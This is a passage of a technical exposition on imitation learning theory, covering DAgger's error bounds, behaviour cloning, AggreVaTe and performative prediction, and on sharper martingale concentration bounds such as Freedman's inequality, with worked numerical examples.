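The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, records the expert's runs and fits a policy to them like any other labelled data set. Suppose the fitted policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations the expert meets. By the union bound, a run contains a disagreement with probability at most $H\varepsilon$. The policy behaves exactly like the expert until the first disagreement, after which it may face situations absent from its training data and may go wrong at every remaining step. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most $H \times H\varepsilon = H^2\varepsilon$.

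For $H = 50$ and an error rate of 1%, this is 25 mistakes per run. Fifty unconnected decisions would produce only 0.5.

Some tasks come close to this bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which each correct output depends on the one before. After a mistake, the policy builds on its own wrong output and stays wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. At step $k$ it is wrong with probability $(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^k)/2$. With the same numbers as before, it makes 9.4 mistakes per run on average, about 19 times as many as the error rate on expert data would predict. For small $\varepsilon$ the total is roughly $H^2\varepsilon/2$.

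### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues proposed collecting labels for the situations the learner itself gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), repeats three steps for $n$ rounds.

1. The current policy $h_{t-1}$ performs the task $m$ times. At each step, the expert takes the decision instead with probability $\beta_t$.
2. The expert labels every situation in these runs with the action the expert would have chosen there.
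3. The program adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and trains $h_t$ on the whole collection.

The expert usually makes every decision in the first round ($\beta_1 = 1$), and in the simplest version it makes none after that. Letting the expert make more of the decisions keeps poor early policies from filling the data set with situations that later policies will never meet. After the last round, the program returns the policy that does best in validation.

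Computing the online losses requires no extra labels. The expert already labels the runs of round $t$, so the program only needs to score $h_{t-1}$ on those labels before training on them.

### Deriving the finite-sample bound

Let $D_t$ be the distribution of situations in round $t$, including the effects of any decisions by the expert, and let $R_t(h)$ be the risk of $h$ on it. Let $\hat R_{tj}(h)$ be the average loss of $h$ over the $H$ steps of the $j$-th run in round $t$. The proof rests on the differences

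$$Y_{tj} = R_t(h_{t-1}) - \hat R_{tj}(h_{t-1}).$$

The history fixes $h_{t-1}$ and $\beta_t$ before the run starts, so each $Y_{tj}$ has mean zero given everything earlier. Taken in order, first all the runs of round 1, then those of round 2 and so on, they form $mn$ martingale differences. Each lies between $-b$ and $b$, and the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality in its symmetric form bounds their average by

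$$b\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{mn}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of steps $H$ does not appear under the root. The steps of a run depend on one another, so a run counts as one observation however long it is.

This bounds the risk on $D_t$, but the user needs $\rho(h_{t-1})$, the risk when the expert is gone. The expert stays out of a whole run with probability $(1-\beta_t)^H$, and such runs follow the self-induced distribution exactly. The other runs can distort the average loss by at most $b$, so

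$$\rho(h_{t-1}) \le R_t(h_{t-1}) + b\left(1-(1-\beta_t)^H\right) \le R_t(h_{t-1}) + b\min(1, H\beta_t).$$

Ross and colleagues have $2b$ in place of $b$, because they measure the gap between the two distributions in a way that counts each shift of probability twice. If $\beta_t$ never increases and exceeds $1/H$ in the first $n_\beta$ rounds, their version adds up to

$$E = \frac{2b}{n}\left[n_\beta + H\sum_{t=n_\beta+1}^n \beta_t\right].$$

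Write $\hat R_t(h)$ for the average of $\hat R_{tj}(h)$ over the $m$ runs of round $t$. Let $\hat\varepsilon_n$ be the lowest average loss that any single policy in the class achieves on all the collected data, and $\gamma_n$ the learner's regret divided by $n$. The full chain is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_t \rho(h_{t-1}) &\le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n \rho(h_{t-1}) \\
&\le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n R_t(h_{t-1}) + E \\
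&= \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n \hat R_t(h_{t-1}) + \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{t=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^m Y_{tj} + E \\
&\le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n \hat R_t(h_{t-1}) + b\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{mn}} + E \\
&= \hat\varepsilon_n + \gamma_n + b\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{mn}} + E.
\end{aligned}$$

This is Theorem 4.2 of Ross and colleagues. Their proof has a misprint in the step that introduces $E$. Both sides use the distribution of the learner acting alone, but the right-hand side should use $R_t$, the distribution of the runs that took place. With the printed subscripts, the next line does not hold, because the recorded losses come from runs in which the expert may have acted. The proof of their Theorem 4.1, for unlimited data, has the same misprint and also lacks a factor of $1/n$ in front of the comparator's total loss.

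### How many runs the bound needs

A margin of $1/H$ per step amounts to one extra mistake per run, so it is a natural target. With $b = 1$, reaching it takes

$$mn = 2H^2\ln(1/\delta)$$

runs. For $H = 50$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this is about 15,000, or 750,000 expert labels. With the tighter constant derived earlier, about 3,750 runs are enough. Twice as many steps require four times as many runs under either constant. Ross and colleagues expect that strongly convex losses would reduce the requirement from order $H^2$ to order $H$.

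Suppose a trainer uses 1,000 rounds of 15 runs, the expert acts only in the first round, and the average online loss is 0.04. The published constants give a bound of $0.04 + 0.02 + 0.002 = 0.062$ on the average of $\rho(h_{t-1})$, or 3.1 mistakes per run of 50 steps. The tighter constants give 0.051, or about 2.6 mistakes.

The margin doesn't depend on how the runs are divided among the rounds, but $E$ shrinks only as the number of rounds grows. If the expert's share falls by 10% each round, so that $\beta_t = 0.9^{t-1}$, then $E$ is about $94/n$ for $H = 50$. Reducing it to $1/H$ takes about 4,700 rounds, or half as many with the tighter constant. If the share instead stays at 10%, $E$ remains large however many rounds there are, because the expert acts at least once in 99.5% of runs.

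*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) also reports that frequent switching makes the system oscillate, so human experts struggle to give useful corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert watches and takes over only when the system enters an unsafe state. The coin-toss formula for $E$ doesn't cover this variant, but the same argument works with the probability of a takeover in place of $1-(1-\beta_t)^H$, because the learner's run and the supervised run are identical until the first takeover. If experts intervene in 30% of runs, the correction term can be as large as $0.3b$. The expert must also label the steps at which the learner was in control, or the online losses will be incomplete.

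### Why no union over policies appears

The best policy in hindsight depends on the data, which depend on the iterates. As with the random comparators discussed earlier, bounding this policy's risk would require a union bound over the class or an equivalent argument. Theorem 4.2 avoids this because $\hat\varepsilon_n$ is a training loss on the data already collected. Only the bound on the sum of the $Y_{tj}$ can fail.

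By the definition of regret, $\hat\varepsilon_n + \gamma_n$ is the average online loss, so a trainer who has recorded that loss doesn't need to know either term. The split is useful before training, for predicting how low the loss will go. For strongly convex losses, $\gamma_n$ provably shrinks almost as fast as $1/n$ when each round trains on all earlier data, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

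A small $\gamma_n$ helps little if $\hat\varepsilon_n$ is large. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that DAgger's bounds assume, among other things, that a low loss is achievable in the visited situations. This assumption can fail if the expert has information that the policy lacks, because no policy can then copy all of the expert's decisions.

### When agreeing with the expert is the wrong goal

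A single mistake can raise the total cost by far more than one unit. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total future cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that a policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uH\rho(h)$. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound is linear in $H$. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is again quadratic.

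The comparator term has a related weakness. It measures how well a policy could have copied the expert in the situations the learner reached, even if the learner should never have reached them. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates this with a car near a cliff. DAgger may learn a policy that drives straight off the edge, because the expert keeps the wheel straight in mid-air and the policy may therefore agree with the expert almost perfectly from then on.

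Their algorithm AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) trains the policy on the cost of actions instead of disagreement with the expert. The current policy drives up to a random step, one action is tried there, and the expert takes over for the rest of the run. The training signal is the total cost from that step onwards, so driving off the cliff has a high loss even if it makes the later steps easy.

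Collecting this information takes many runs, because each run gives AggreVaTe a single cost for a single action, whereas it gives DAgger $H$ labels. In Ross and Bagnell's finite-sample theorem for one version of the algorithm, the Hoeffding–Azuma margin is also under a second square root, so halving its contribution can take 16 times as many runs.

AggreVaTe can also fail if the expert is much better than every policy in the class. Suppose a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. The expert can drive the short road safely, so the recorded costs of taking that road are low and the learner chooses it. If no policy in the class can steer precisely enough, the learner eventually falls, even though a policy that takes the long road would have arrived safely.

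### Which policy to keep

With independent data, a trainer can average the iterates whenever the loss is convex. With self-induced data this fails, because $\rho$ need not be convex even when the loss in each situation is. The following example shows why. A policy has one parameter $w$ between 0 and 1. It first chooses France with probability $w$ and Britain otherwise, and the expert accepts either choice. It then drives on the right with probability $w$, which is correct in France and wrong in Britain. The loss at the second step is $w$ in Britain and $1-w$ in France, both of which are convex, but the expected number of mistakes per run is

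$$(1-w)\,w + w\,(1-w) = 2w(1-w).$$

A policy with $w = 0$ always drives on the left in Britain, and one with $w = 1$ always drives on the right in France, so neither makes a mistake. Their average, $w = 1/2$, drives on the wrong side of the road in half of its runs.

The same example shows why one must draw a single iterate at the start of a run and use it for all $H$ steps, as Ross and colleagues specify. Drawing a new iterate at every step would produce exactly this bad average. With a single draw, the expected loss is the average of $\rho(h_{t-1})$, which the theorem bounds.

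Scoring each iterate on the examples that come after it, as Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues do, fails for a different reason. Later examples come from runs of later policies. If those policies all drive in France, the flawless British driver appears to be wrong every time. The more dangerous error is the opposite one, where a policy that cannot recover from its own mistakes looks good on data from later policies that rarely make any. In Kääriäinen's example, a policy with a 19% error rate on its own runs could show a 1% error rate on such a test.

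Fresh test runs avoid both problems, provided each candidate performs the task itself. The candidates can't share a test set, so choosing among seven policies with 1,000 runs each takes 7,000 runs. The margin at 95% confidence is then 0.050. Freezing the policy for the last rounds of training amounts to the same test, as long as the expert doesn't intervene. If one can measure performance on the task directly, for example by counting falls from the track, the test runs don't need expert labels.

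The final policy still has no general guarantee, but Ross and Bagnell point out that it inherits one if the distribution of visited situations converges during training.

### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task, with linear models and 20 rounds of training. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the program steered a kart around a track floating in space, using a 25-by-19-pixel image. A human supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With SMILe, an earlier method that mixes policies at random, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15.

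In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and the learner saw only features of the screen. Each round added 5,000 labelled situations. Performance was the average distance Mario travelled in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger reached 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round and 3,030 when the expert's share of the actions halved each round. When that share fell by only 10% per round, DAgger was still improving at the end. The behaviour-cloning policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the training data contained no examples of getting free.

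The handwriting task was to read about 6,600 words one letter at a time, with the previous guess as an extra input. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy, training with correct previous letters 83.6%, and DAgger 85.5%. The gain was small, probably because the model's own behaviour affected only a small part of each input.

The theorem explains little of this success. Even with the tighter constant and a loss between 0 and 1, the margin after twenty laps is 0.27, which allows for about 270 wrong decisions in a lap of 1,000 decisions.

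These comparisons also don't show whether the situations mattered or just the number of labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the two for a robot that retrieves objects from clutter. With 26,373 labels each, the success rate was 66.7% for expert data and 87.8% for DAgger, which uses labels from situations the learner visited. With 111,555 labels each, the rates were 78.8% and 90.7%.

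DAgger does not help when a policy fails for reasons other than compounding errors. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), cloned policies scored 0% on two animal-tracking tasks both before and after fine-tuning with DAgger. The study attributes the failure to task difficulty rather than compounding errors.

### The case for plain imitation

The quadratic bound on behaviour cloning's total error assumes a fixed error rate per step, but that rate depends on the amount of data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the rate can shrink as runs get longer, so that the total error grows only in proportion to $H$.

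A simple case shows the mechanism. Suppose the class has $N$ deterministic policies, one of which is the expert. Let $p$ be the probability that a given policy disagrees with the expert somewhere in an expert run. That policy matches all of $n$ recorded runs with probability $(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$. By a union bound over the class, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every policy that matches all the data has

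$$p \le \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length of the runs doesn't appear, because a longer run gives a wrong policy more chances to disagree with the expert. The policy and the expert behave identically until their first disagreement, so $p$ is also the probability that the policy's own run departs from what the expert would have done. Such a departure adds at most $H$ to the run's cost. With 1,000 policies, 10,000 runs, $H = 50$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the expected extra cost is at most 0.05 per run.

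Foster and colleagues extend this to classes with probabilistic policies by minimising the log loss. The sum of the log losses over a run is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions, so the method fits entire runs instead of separate steps. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to the class, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

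$$8H\,\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{n}.$$

This is 0.42 in the example. If the total reward for a run is at most 1, as when an answer is scored only as right or wrong, the factor $H$ disappears.

They also prove that no interactive method can improve on the log-loss bound for all classes. For every $H$ and $n$ there is a problem with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies in which any algorithm loses at least a constant times $H/n$, even if it can query the expert during training and the expert recovers easily from mistakes.

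Interaction can still help for particular classes. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, $\ln N$ itself grows in proportion to $H$, and the cost of cloning is quadratic again. For this case, Foster and colleagues analyse a version of DAgger with the log loss. It trains a separate exponential-weights learner for each step and outputs a random iterate. Its bound is proportional to

$$\frac{u}{n}\sum_{k=1}^H \ln\frac{N_k H}{\delta},$$

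where $N_k$ is the number of candidate rules for step $k$. The $H$ inside the logarithm comes from a union over the steps. With 10 rules per step, $u = 1$ and the other numbers as before, this is 0.046, compared with 0.59 for cloning, ignoring constants. If all the steps share the same 10 rules, cloning has the lower value, 0.026 against 0.046.

Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which the expert's first decision is very hard to copy but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger needs only a few runs, while cloning has to learn the hard decision. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the loss from cloning did not grow with run length after they rescaled the rewards. It did grow in a bracket-closing task, where longer sequences require a more complex policy.

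These results assume that the policy class contains the expert, which is rarely exactly true. If every policy in the class has some unavoidable error per step, that error can still compound. The robot experiment shows that data from situations the learner itself reaches can help much more than extra expert data, although we can't tell from the theory which of its assumptions failed there.

A noisy expert can make the difference much larger. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) considers experts who sometimes choose the wrong action, and the learner must match what the expert would do without the noise. Learning from recorded runs alone can then require a number of runs exponential in $H$, which an interactive learner avoids. For instance, if the expert is right 75% of the time, only about one run in 1.8 million contains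 50 correct decisions in a row, so recorded data will almost never show the state those decisions lead to. An interactive learner can work out the right action at each early step from repeated labels and reach that state itself.

Their algorithm also saves labels by querying the expert only when the learner's prediction is uncertain. These steps are not representative of the run, so obtaining the bound on online losses also requires labelling a random sample of the other steps.

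### Learning from experts who play against each other

In a game, the situations a player faces also depend on the opponent. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The experts play a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The aim is to learn a pair with the same property.

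Expert data can fail completely when there is more than one player. Two chess masters who always play the same opening leave no record of how to answer any other. A learner can copy their games perfectly and still lose to an opponent who opens differently. Freihaut and colleagues construct a game in which this weakness remains even with unlimited expert data and full knowledge of the rules. In the single-player case, a learner needs only enough data about the expert's own path.

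The first remedy, MAIL-BRO, assumes access to a procedure that finds the best reply to any strategy. In each round the learner plays against that best reply, and the expert labels one of the situations that arise. The number of queries needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. A second algorithm, MURMAIL, does not need this procedure. It trains an opponent to steer the game towards situations where the learner differs most from the expert. Its query count grows as $\varepsilon^{-8}$, so halving the error takes 256 times as many queries.

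Both algorithms pick a round at random and return its pair of strategies, with a guarantee that holds on average over this random choice. In the experiments, MURMAIL kept improving in a game where cloning failed. Cloning could be more efficient when the expert data did cover the important replies.

### Predictions that change outcomes

A forecast can affect its own accuracy even when the forecaster chooses no actions. If a respected analyst predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Researchers call such predictions *performative*. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses online-to-batch conversion to show that these forecasts can still be reliable in a precise sense.

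In each round, a case with features $x_t$ arrives from a fixed distribution, the current model predicts a value $p_t$ between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y_t$ follows a distribution that may depend on both $x_t$ and $p_t$. A *test* is a function $c(x, p)$ with values between $-1$ and 1 that picks out or weights certain cases. A forecaster passes the test if $c(x,p)(p-y)$ averages close to zero. For example, the constant test $c = 1$ checks whether predictions are right on average, and another test might check this only for patients over 60 with a predicted risk above 30%.

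Suppose an online algorithm keeps the sum of $c(x_t,p_t)(p_t-y_t)$ between $-\text{Reg}_n$ and $\text{Reg}_n$ for every test in a finite set $\mathcal{C}$. Perdomo's Theorem 3.4 concerns the random iterate, drawn afresh for each case. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it satisfies for every test

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,p)(p-y)\big]\right| \le \frac{\text{Reg}_n}{n} + 4\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{C}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

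The proof applies the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality to each test and takes a union bound over all of them, because each test, unlike DAgger's comparator term, is a separate claim about future data. For 1,000 tests, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 0.126. Each gap lies in an interval of width 2, and a direct calculation with that width gives 0.046.

The union term is often not the largest part of the bound. For an arbitrary finite set of tests that are continuous in $p$, the algorithm Perdomo uses has $\text{Reg}_n/n = \sqrt{|\mathcal{C}|/n}$, which is 0.32 in this example. For linear tests, it is $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.014, regardless of the number of tests.

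The proof does not assume that outcomes respond smoothly to predictions, a condition that most earlier work on performative prediction needed. It allows an outcome to change abruptly when a forecast crosses 50%, because the martingale argument uses only the fact that each prediction precedes its outcome. However, the features must come from a fixed distribution that the predictions do not affect, so the theorem does not apply to a driving model whose steering changes the next image it sees.

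Perdomo also shows that useless forecasts can pass every test. Suppose a bank fails with probability 1/2 when the analyst forecasts 50%, and fails for certain when the analyst forecasts 100%. An analyst who always announces 50% passes every test, because the forecasts match the true probabilities. The squared loss is 0.25, and no other forecast would have scored better on the resulting data. Perdomo calls such a predictor *performatively stable*. A forecast of 100% would also have come true, with a loss of zero, which makes it *performatively optimal* under squared loss, even though it is worse for the depositors because it makes the bank certain to fail.

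## Sharper bounds when the losses are small or vary little

Suppose a classifier makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. Its average online loss is 0.01, and the basic inequality bounds the average risk of its iterates by 0.0222 with 95% confidence. The margin of 0.0122 is larger than the loss, and a classifier with 3,000 mistakes would get the same margin. This is because Hoeffding's lemma allows for the largest possible variance, 1/4, whereas a mistake that happens with probability 0.01 has a variance of only 0.0099.

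The waste is greater in comparisons with the best model in a class. In Orabona's guessing game, regret adds at most 0.0041 to the bound on excess risk after 10,000 rounds, while the two-event margin adds 0.0272. After a million rounds the figures are 0.00006 and 0.0027. The regret per round shrinks almost as fast as $1/n$, but the margin shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so after many rounds the margin makes up nearly all of the bound.

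### Replacing the range with the variance

Freedman's inequality, from 1975, is the martingale counterpart of Bernstein's inequality for independent quantities. Let $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ be martingale differences, none larger than $c$, with sum $S_n$. Let $V_n$ be the sum of their conditional variances, meaning the variance of each $X_t$ given the history before it. In its usual form, the inequality is

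$$\Pr(S_n \ge \lambda \text{ and } V_n \le v) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda^2}{2(v + c\lambda/3)}\right).$$

If $\lambda$ is small compared with $v/c$, this is close to $e^{-\lambda^2/(2v)}$. The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality has the same form with $nb^2/4$ in place of $v$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives a limit on $S_n$ of at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln(1/\delta)} + \frac{2c}{3}\ln(1/\delta).$$

A slightly weaker version has a shorter proof. For every $x \le 1$, $e^x \le 1 + x + (e-2)x^2$. Put $x = sX_t$ with $0 < s \le 1/c$ and take the expected value given the history. The middle term vanishes, and the last becomes $(e-2)s^2$ times the conditional variance. It follows that $\exp(sS_t - (e-2)s^2V_t)$ is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1, like the sceptic's money in the betting game. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

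$$S_n \le (e-2)\,s\,V_n + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{s}.$$

By Ville's inequality, the same statement holds simultaneously for all rounds. *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, 2023) uses this linear version, which is convenient when $V_n$ is random.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the square of the loss is at most the loss, so its variance is at most its mean. If the average risk over 10,000 rounds is at most 0.01, then $V_n \le 100$. At $\delta = 0.05$ the leading term of Freedman's margin is

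$$\frac{\sqrt{2 \times 100 \times 2.996}}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0024,$$

and the second term adds 0.0002. The Hoeffding–Azuma margin is 0.0122, or 0.0245 with the larger published constant. The linear version gives 0.0029 with the best choice of $s$.

### Working from the observed loss

The calculation above assumes a limit on the average risk, which is the quantity we want to bound. The way out is to leave the unknown risk on both sides of the inequality and solve for it. Write $\mu$ for the average risk and $\hat\ell$ for the average online loss. Since $V_n \le n\mu$, the linear version becomes

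$$\big(1-(e-2)s\big)\,\mu \le \hat\ell + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{sn}.$$

The best $s$ depends on the loss, but the trainer must choose $s$ before seeing it. Over 10,000 rounds, $s$ near 1/4 suits an average loss of 0.01, and $s$ near 1/16 suits 0.12. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, in their 2005 paper and its 2008 journal version, make the bound adapt to the observed loss. They divide the possible totals into slices, apply Freedman's inequality to each and take a union bound. The observed loss then determines which slice's bound applies. Up to logarithms, the margin is the sum of a term proportional to $\sqrt{\hat\ell/n}$ and a term proportional to $1/n$.

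A coarse version of this idea needs only eight values, $s = 1, 1/2, 1/4, \ldots, 1/128$. If each gets a failure probability of $\delta/8$, all eight inequalities hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, so after the run one can use whichever gives the lowest bound. The table shows the results for 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Average online loss | Bound from Hoeffding–Azuma | Bound from Freedman with eight values of $s$ |
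|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0122 | 0.0016 |
| 0.001 | 0.0132 | 0.0031 |
| 0.01 | 0.0222 | 0.0147 |
| 0.05 | 0.0622 | 0.0594 |
| 0.12 | 0.1322 | 0.1341 |
| 0.30 | 0.3122 | 0.3226 |

The two methods give the same bound when the average loss is about 0.08. Above that, the union bound and the crude estimate of the variance loosen the result by more than Freedman's inequality tightens it.

Neither method needs independent data, so the improvement also applies to imitation learning. For a task of $H = 50$ steps, the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality needed about 3,750 runs to reach a margin of $1/H$, and this number grew in proportion to $H^2$. If the average online loss is $1/H$, the inequality above with $s = 1/3$ needs about 870 runs, and the number grows only in proportion to $H$.

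Losses can also be large but steady. Suppose they average 0.5 with a conditional variance of 0.01. Freedman's margin with the true variance is still about 0.0026, but replacing the variance with the mean gives more than 0.017, which is worse than Hoeffding–Azuma. The remedy is to estimate the variance from the recorded losses, as in some bounds for language models.

### Strongly convex losses

To compare the learner with the best model, Kakade and Tewari (2009) apply Freedman's inequality to the difference between the learner's loss and the best model's loss on the same example. Both losses may vary a lot between examples, but as the learner approaches the best model, the two losses become nearly equal on every example, so the variance of their difference falls with the excess risk. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution.

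The guessing game is an example of this. Let the outcomes have mean $g^*$, which is then the best fixed guess. A guess $h$ has excess risk $(h-g^*)^2$, and the difference between the losses of $h$ and $g^*$ has variance $4(h-g^*)^2$ times the variance of the outcome. The outcome's variance is at most 1/4, so the variance of the difference is at most the excess risk.

The general argument assumes that the loss is $\nu$-strongly convex in the parameters $w$, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as $\frac{\nu}{2}\|w\|^2$, and that moving the parameters by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $Gr$. Let $w^*$ be the best parameters.

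1. Strong convexity makes distance from the optimum costly: $R(w) - R(w^*) \ge \frac{\nu}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2$.
2. The loss difference is at most $G\|w-w^*\|$ in size. Its variance is therefore at most $G^2\|w-w^*\|^2$, which by the first step is at most $\frac{2G^2}{\nu}$ times the excess risk.
3. Let $A$ be the total excess risk of the iterates over the run. In each round, the excess risk minus the observed loss difference is a martingale difference. These add up to at least $A - \text{Regret}_n$, and $V_n \le \frac{2G^2}{\nu}A$. Freedman's inequality then gives $A \le q + \sqrt{aA}$. Here $a = \frac{4G^2}{\nu}\Lambda$, and $q$ is the regret plus a multiple of $\Lambda$. The quantity $\Lambda$ is $\ln(1/\delta)$ plus an allowance for not knowing $A$ in advance.
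4. This is a quadratic inequality in $\sqrt{A}$. It implies $\sqrt{A} \le \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{q}$, and putting this back into the inequality gives $A \le q + \sqrt{aq} + a$.

None of these terms grows like $\sqrt{n}$ if the regret is logarithmic. Dividing by $n$ bounds the average excess risk, and by Jensen's inequality the averaged model $\bar h$ satisfies the same bound. Mehta (2016), in *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning*, restates the theorem as

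$$R(\bar h) - R(g^*) \le \frac{\text{Regret}_n}{n} + 4\sqrt{\frac{G^2\Lambda}{\nu}}\,\frac{\sqrt{\text{Regret}_n}}{n} + \max\!\left(\frac{16G^2}{\nu},\, 6b\right)\frac{\Lambda}{n},$$

with $\Lambda = \ln(4\ln(n)/\delta)$ when the total failure probability is $\delta$.

The constants matter at moderate sample sizes. For the guessing game, where $G = \nu = 2$, the theorem gives a bound of 0.0345 after 10,000 rounds, slightly worse than the 0.0313 from the two-event bound. After a million rounds it gives 0.0004 instead of 0.0028. A direct calculation, using the exact variance relation for this game and the linear version with $s = 1/4$, gives much smaller bounds on the average excess risk, 0.0064 after 10,000 rounds and 0.00009 after a million.

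### Exp-concave losses and the cost of a logarithm

Many common losses are not strongly convex in the parameters. In linear regression, for example, changing the weights in a direction perpendicular to the input leaves the loss on that input unchanged. Mehta extends the argument to *$\alpha$-exp-concave* losses, for which $e^{-\alpha\ell}$ is a concave function of the model. Squared loss in linear regression has this property when predictions and outcomes are bounded.

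The main step is to show that, for every model $h$ in a convex class,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\alpha(\ell(h,Z)-\ell(g^*,Z))}\right] \le 1.$$

To see why, mix a small weight $\theta$ of $h$ into the best model $g^*$. By exp-concavity, the loss of the mixture is at most

$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\!\left((1-\theta)\,e^{-\alpha\ell(g^*,Z)} + \theta\, e^{-\alpha\ell(h,Z)}\right).$$

At $\theta = 0$ the expected value of this expression is the lowest risk in the class. No other $\theta$ gives a lower value, because the mixture also belongs to the class. The derivative of the expected value at zero is therefore non-negative, which is the inequality above.

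The exponential gives extra weight to examples on which $h$ beats $g^*$ by a lot. A model whose loss difference varies widely must therefore have a higher risk than $g^*$, or the expected value would exceed 1. If the difference is never larger than $b$, Mehta shows that its variance is at most $4(1/\alpha + b)$ times the excess risk. The quadratic inequality then works as before, and the averaged model has an excess risk of at most

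$$\frac{\text{Regret}_n}{n} + 4\sqrt{\Big(\frac1\alpha+b\Big)\Lambda}\;\frac{\sqrt{\text{Regret}_n}}{n} + 16\Big(\frac1\alpha+b\Big)\frac{\Lambda}{n}.$$

This holds for any online learner whose iterates stay in the class.

With $d$ parameters, the standard algorithms have a regret of order $d\ln n$, so conversion gives an excess risk of order $(d\ln n + \ln(1/\delta))/n$. The $\ln n$ arises because regret guarantees must hold on every possible sequence, and it is not needed for independent data. Mehta gives a batch method without it, whose excess risk is of order $d\ln(1/\delta)/n$. For $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 examples, the method fits four models to 1,250 examples each and picks the one with the lowest loss on the other 5,000. With ten parameters and ignoring constants, its excess risk is 0.0030, compared with 0.0095 for conversion. At $\delta = 0.00001$, conversion has the lower figure,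 0.0104 compared with 0.0115, because $\ln(1/\delta)$ is multiplied by $d$ in Mehta's bound but not in the conversion bound.

The bound uses the regret of the actual run, which can be much lower than the worst case. If the loss is smooth and some model in the class has zero loss, the regret can stay constant as the number of rounds $n$ grows. The remaining factor is then $\ln\ln n$, which is about 2.2 for 10,000 rounds.

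### When low regret is not enough

Both arguments assume that the iterates belong to the convex class containing $g^*$, so their excess risk is never negative. Many good online learners are *improper*, meaning they can make predictions that no model in the class would make. For example, exponential weights on a finite class predicts with a mixture of the models. In logistic regression, if the loss can vary by up to 10, the factor $1/\alpha$ for learners that stay in the class is about 88,000. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression*, avoid this factor with a learner that mixes predictions and whose regret grows only with the logarithm of the largest allowed weights.

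Step 2 of the argument fails for improper learners because the excess risk no longer limits the variance. For example, suppose the class contains two forecasters, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1, and the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under squared loss, each forecaster has a risk of 1/2, while a forecast of 1/2 has a risk of 1/4. The forecast of 1/2 therefore has an excess risk of $-1/4$, but the difference between its loss and either forecaster's has a variance of 1/4.

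Negative excess risk can also hide failures in an average. Suppose a learner's excess risk is $-0.002$ in 90% of runs and $+0.01$ in the rest. The expected excess risk is $-0.0008$, although one run in ten produces a model clearly worse than the best in the class. Audibert proved in 2008 that this can happen. As van der Hoeven and colleagues recount, exponential weights with squared loss has an expected excess risk of order $1/n$ after conversion, but its high-probability bound cannot be better than order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Training several copies and choosing the best does not solve the problem, because there may be no good copy to choose. Foster, Kale and colleagues used such a scheme for their high-probability result, but later work found the proof incorrect.

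van der Hoeven and colleagues respond by changing the loss that the learner trains on. They score each candidate $f$ on the midpoint between its prediction and the learner's own:

$$\tilde\ell_t(f) = \ell\big(\tfrac12 f(x_t) + \tfrac12 h_{t-1}(x_t),\; y_t\big).$$

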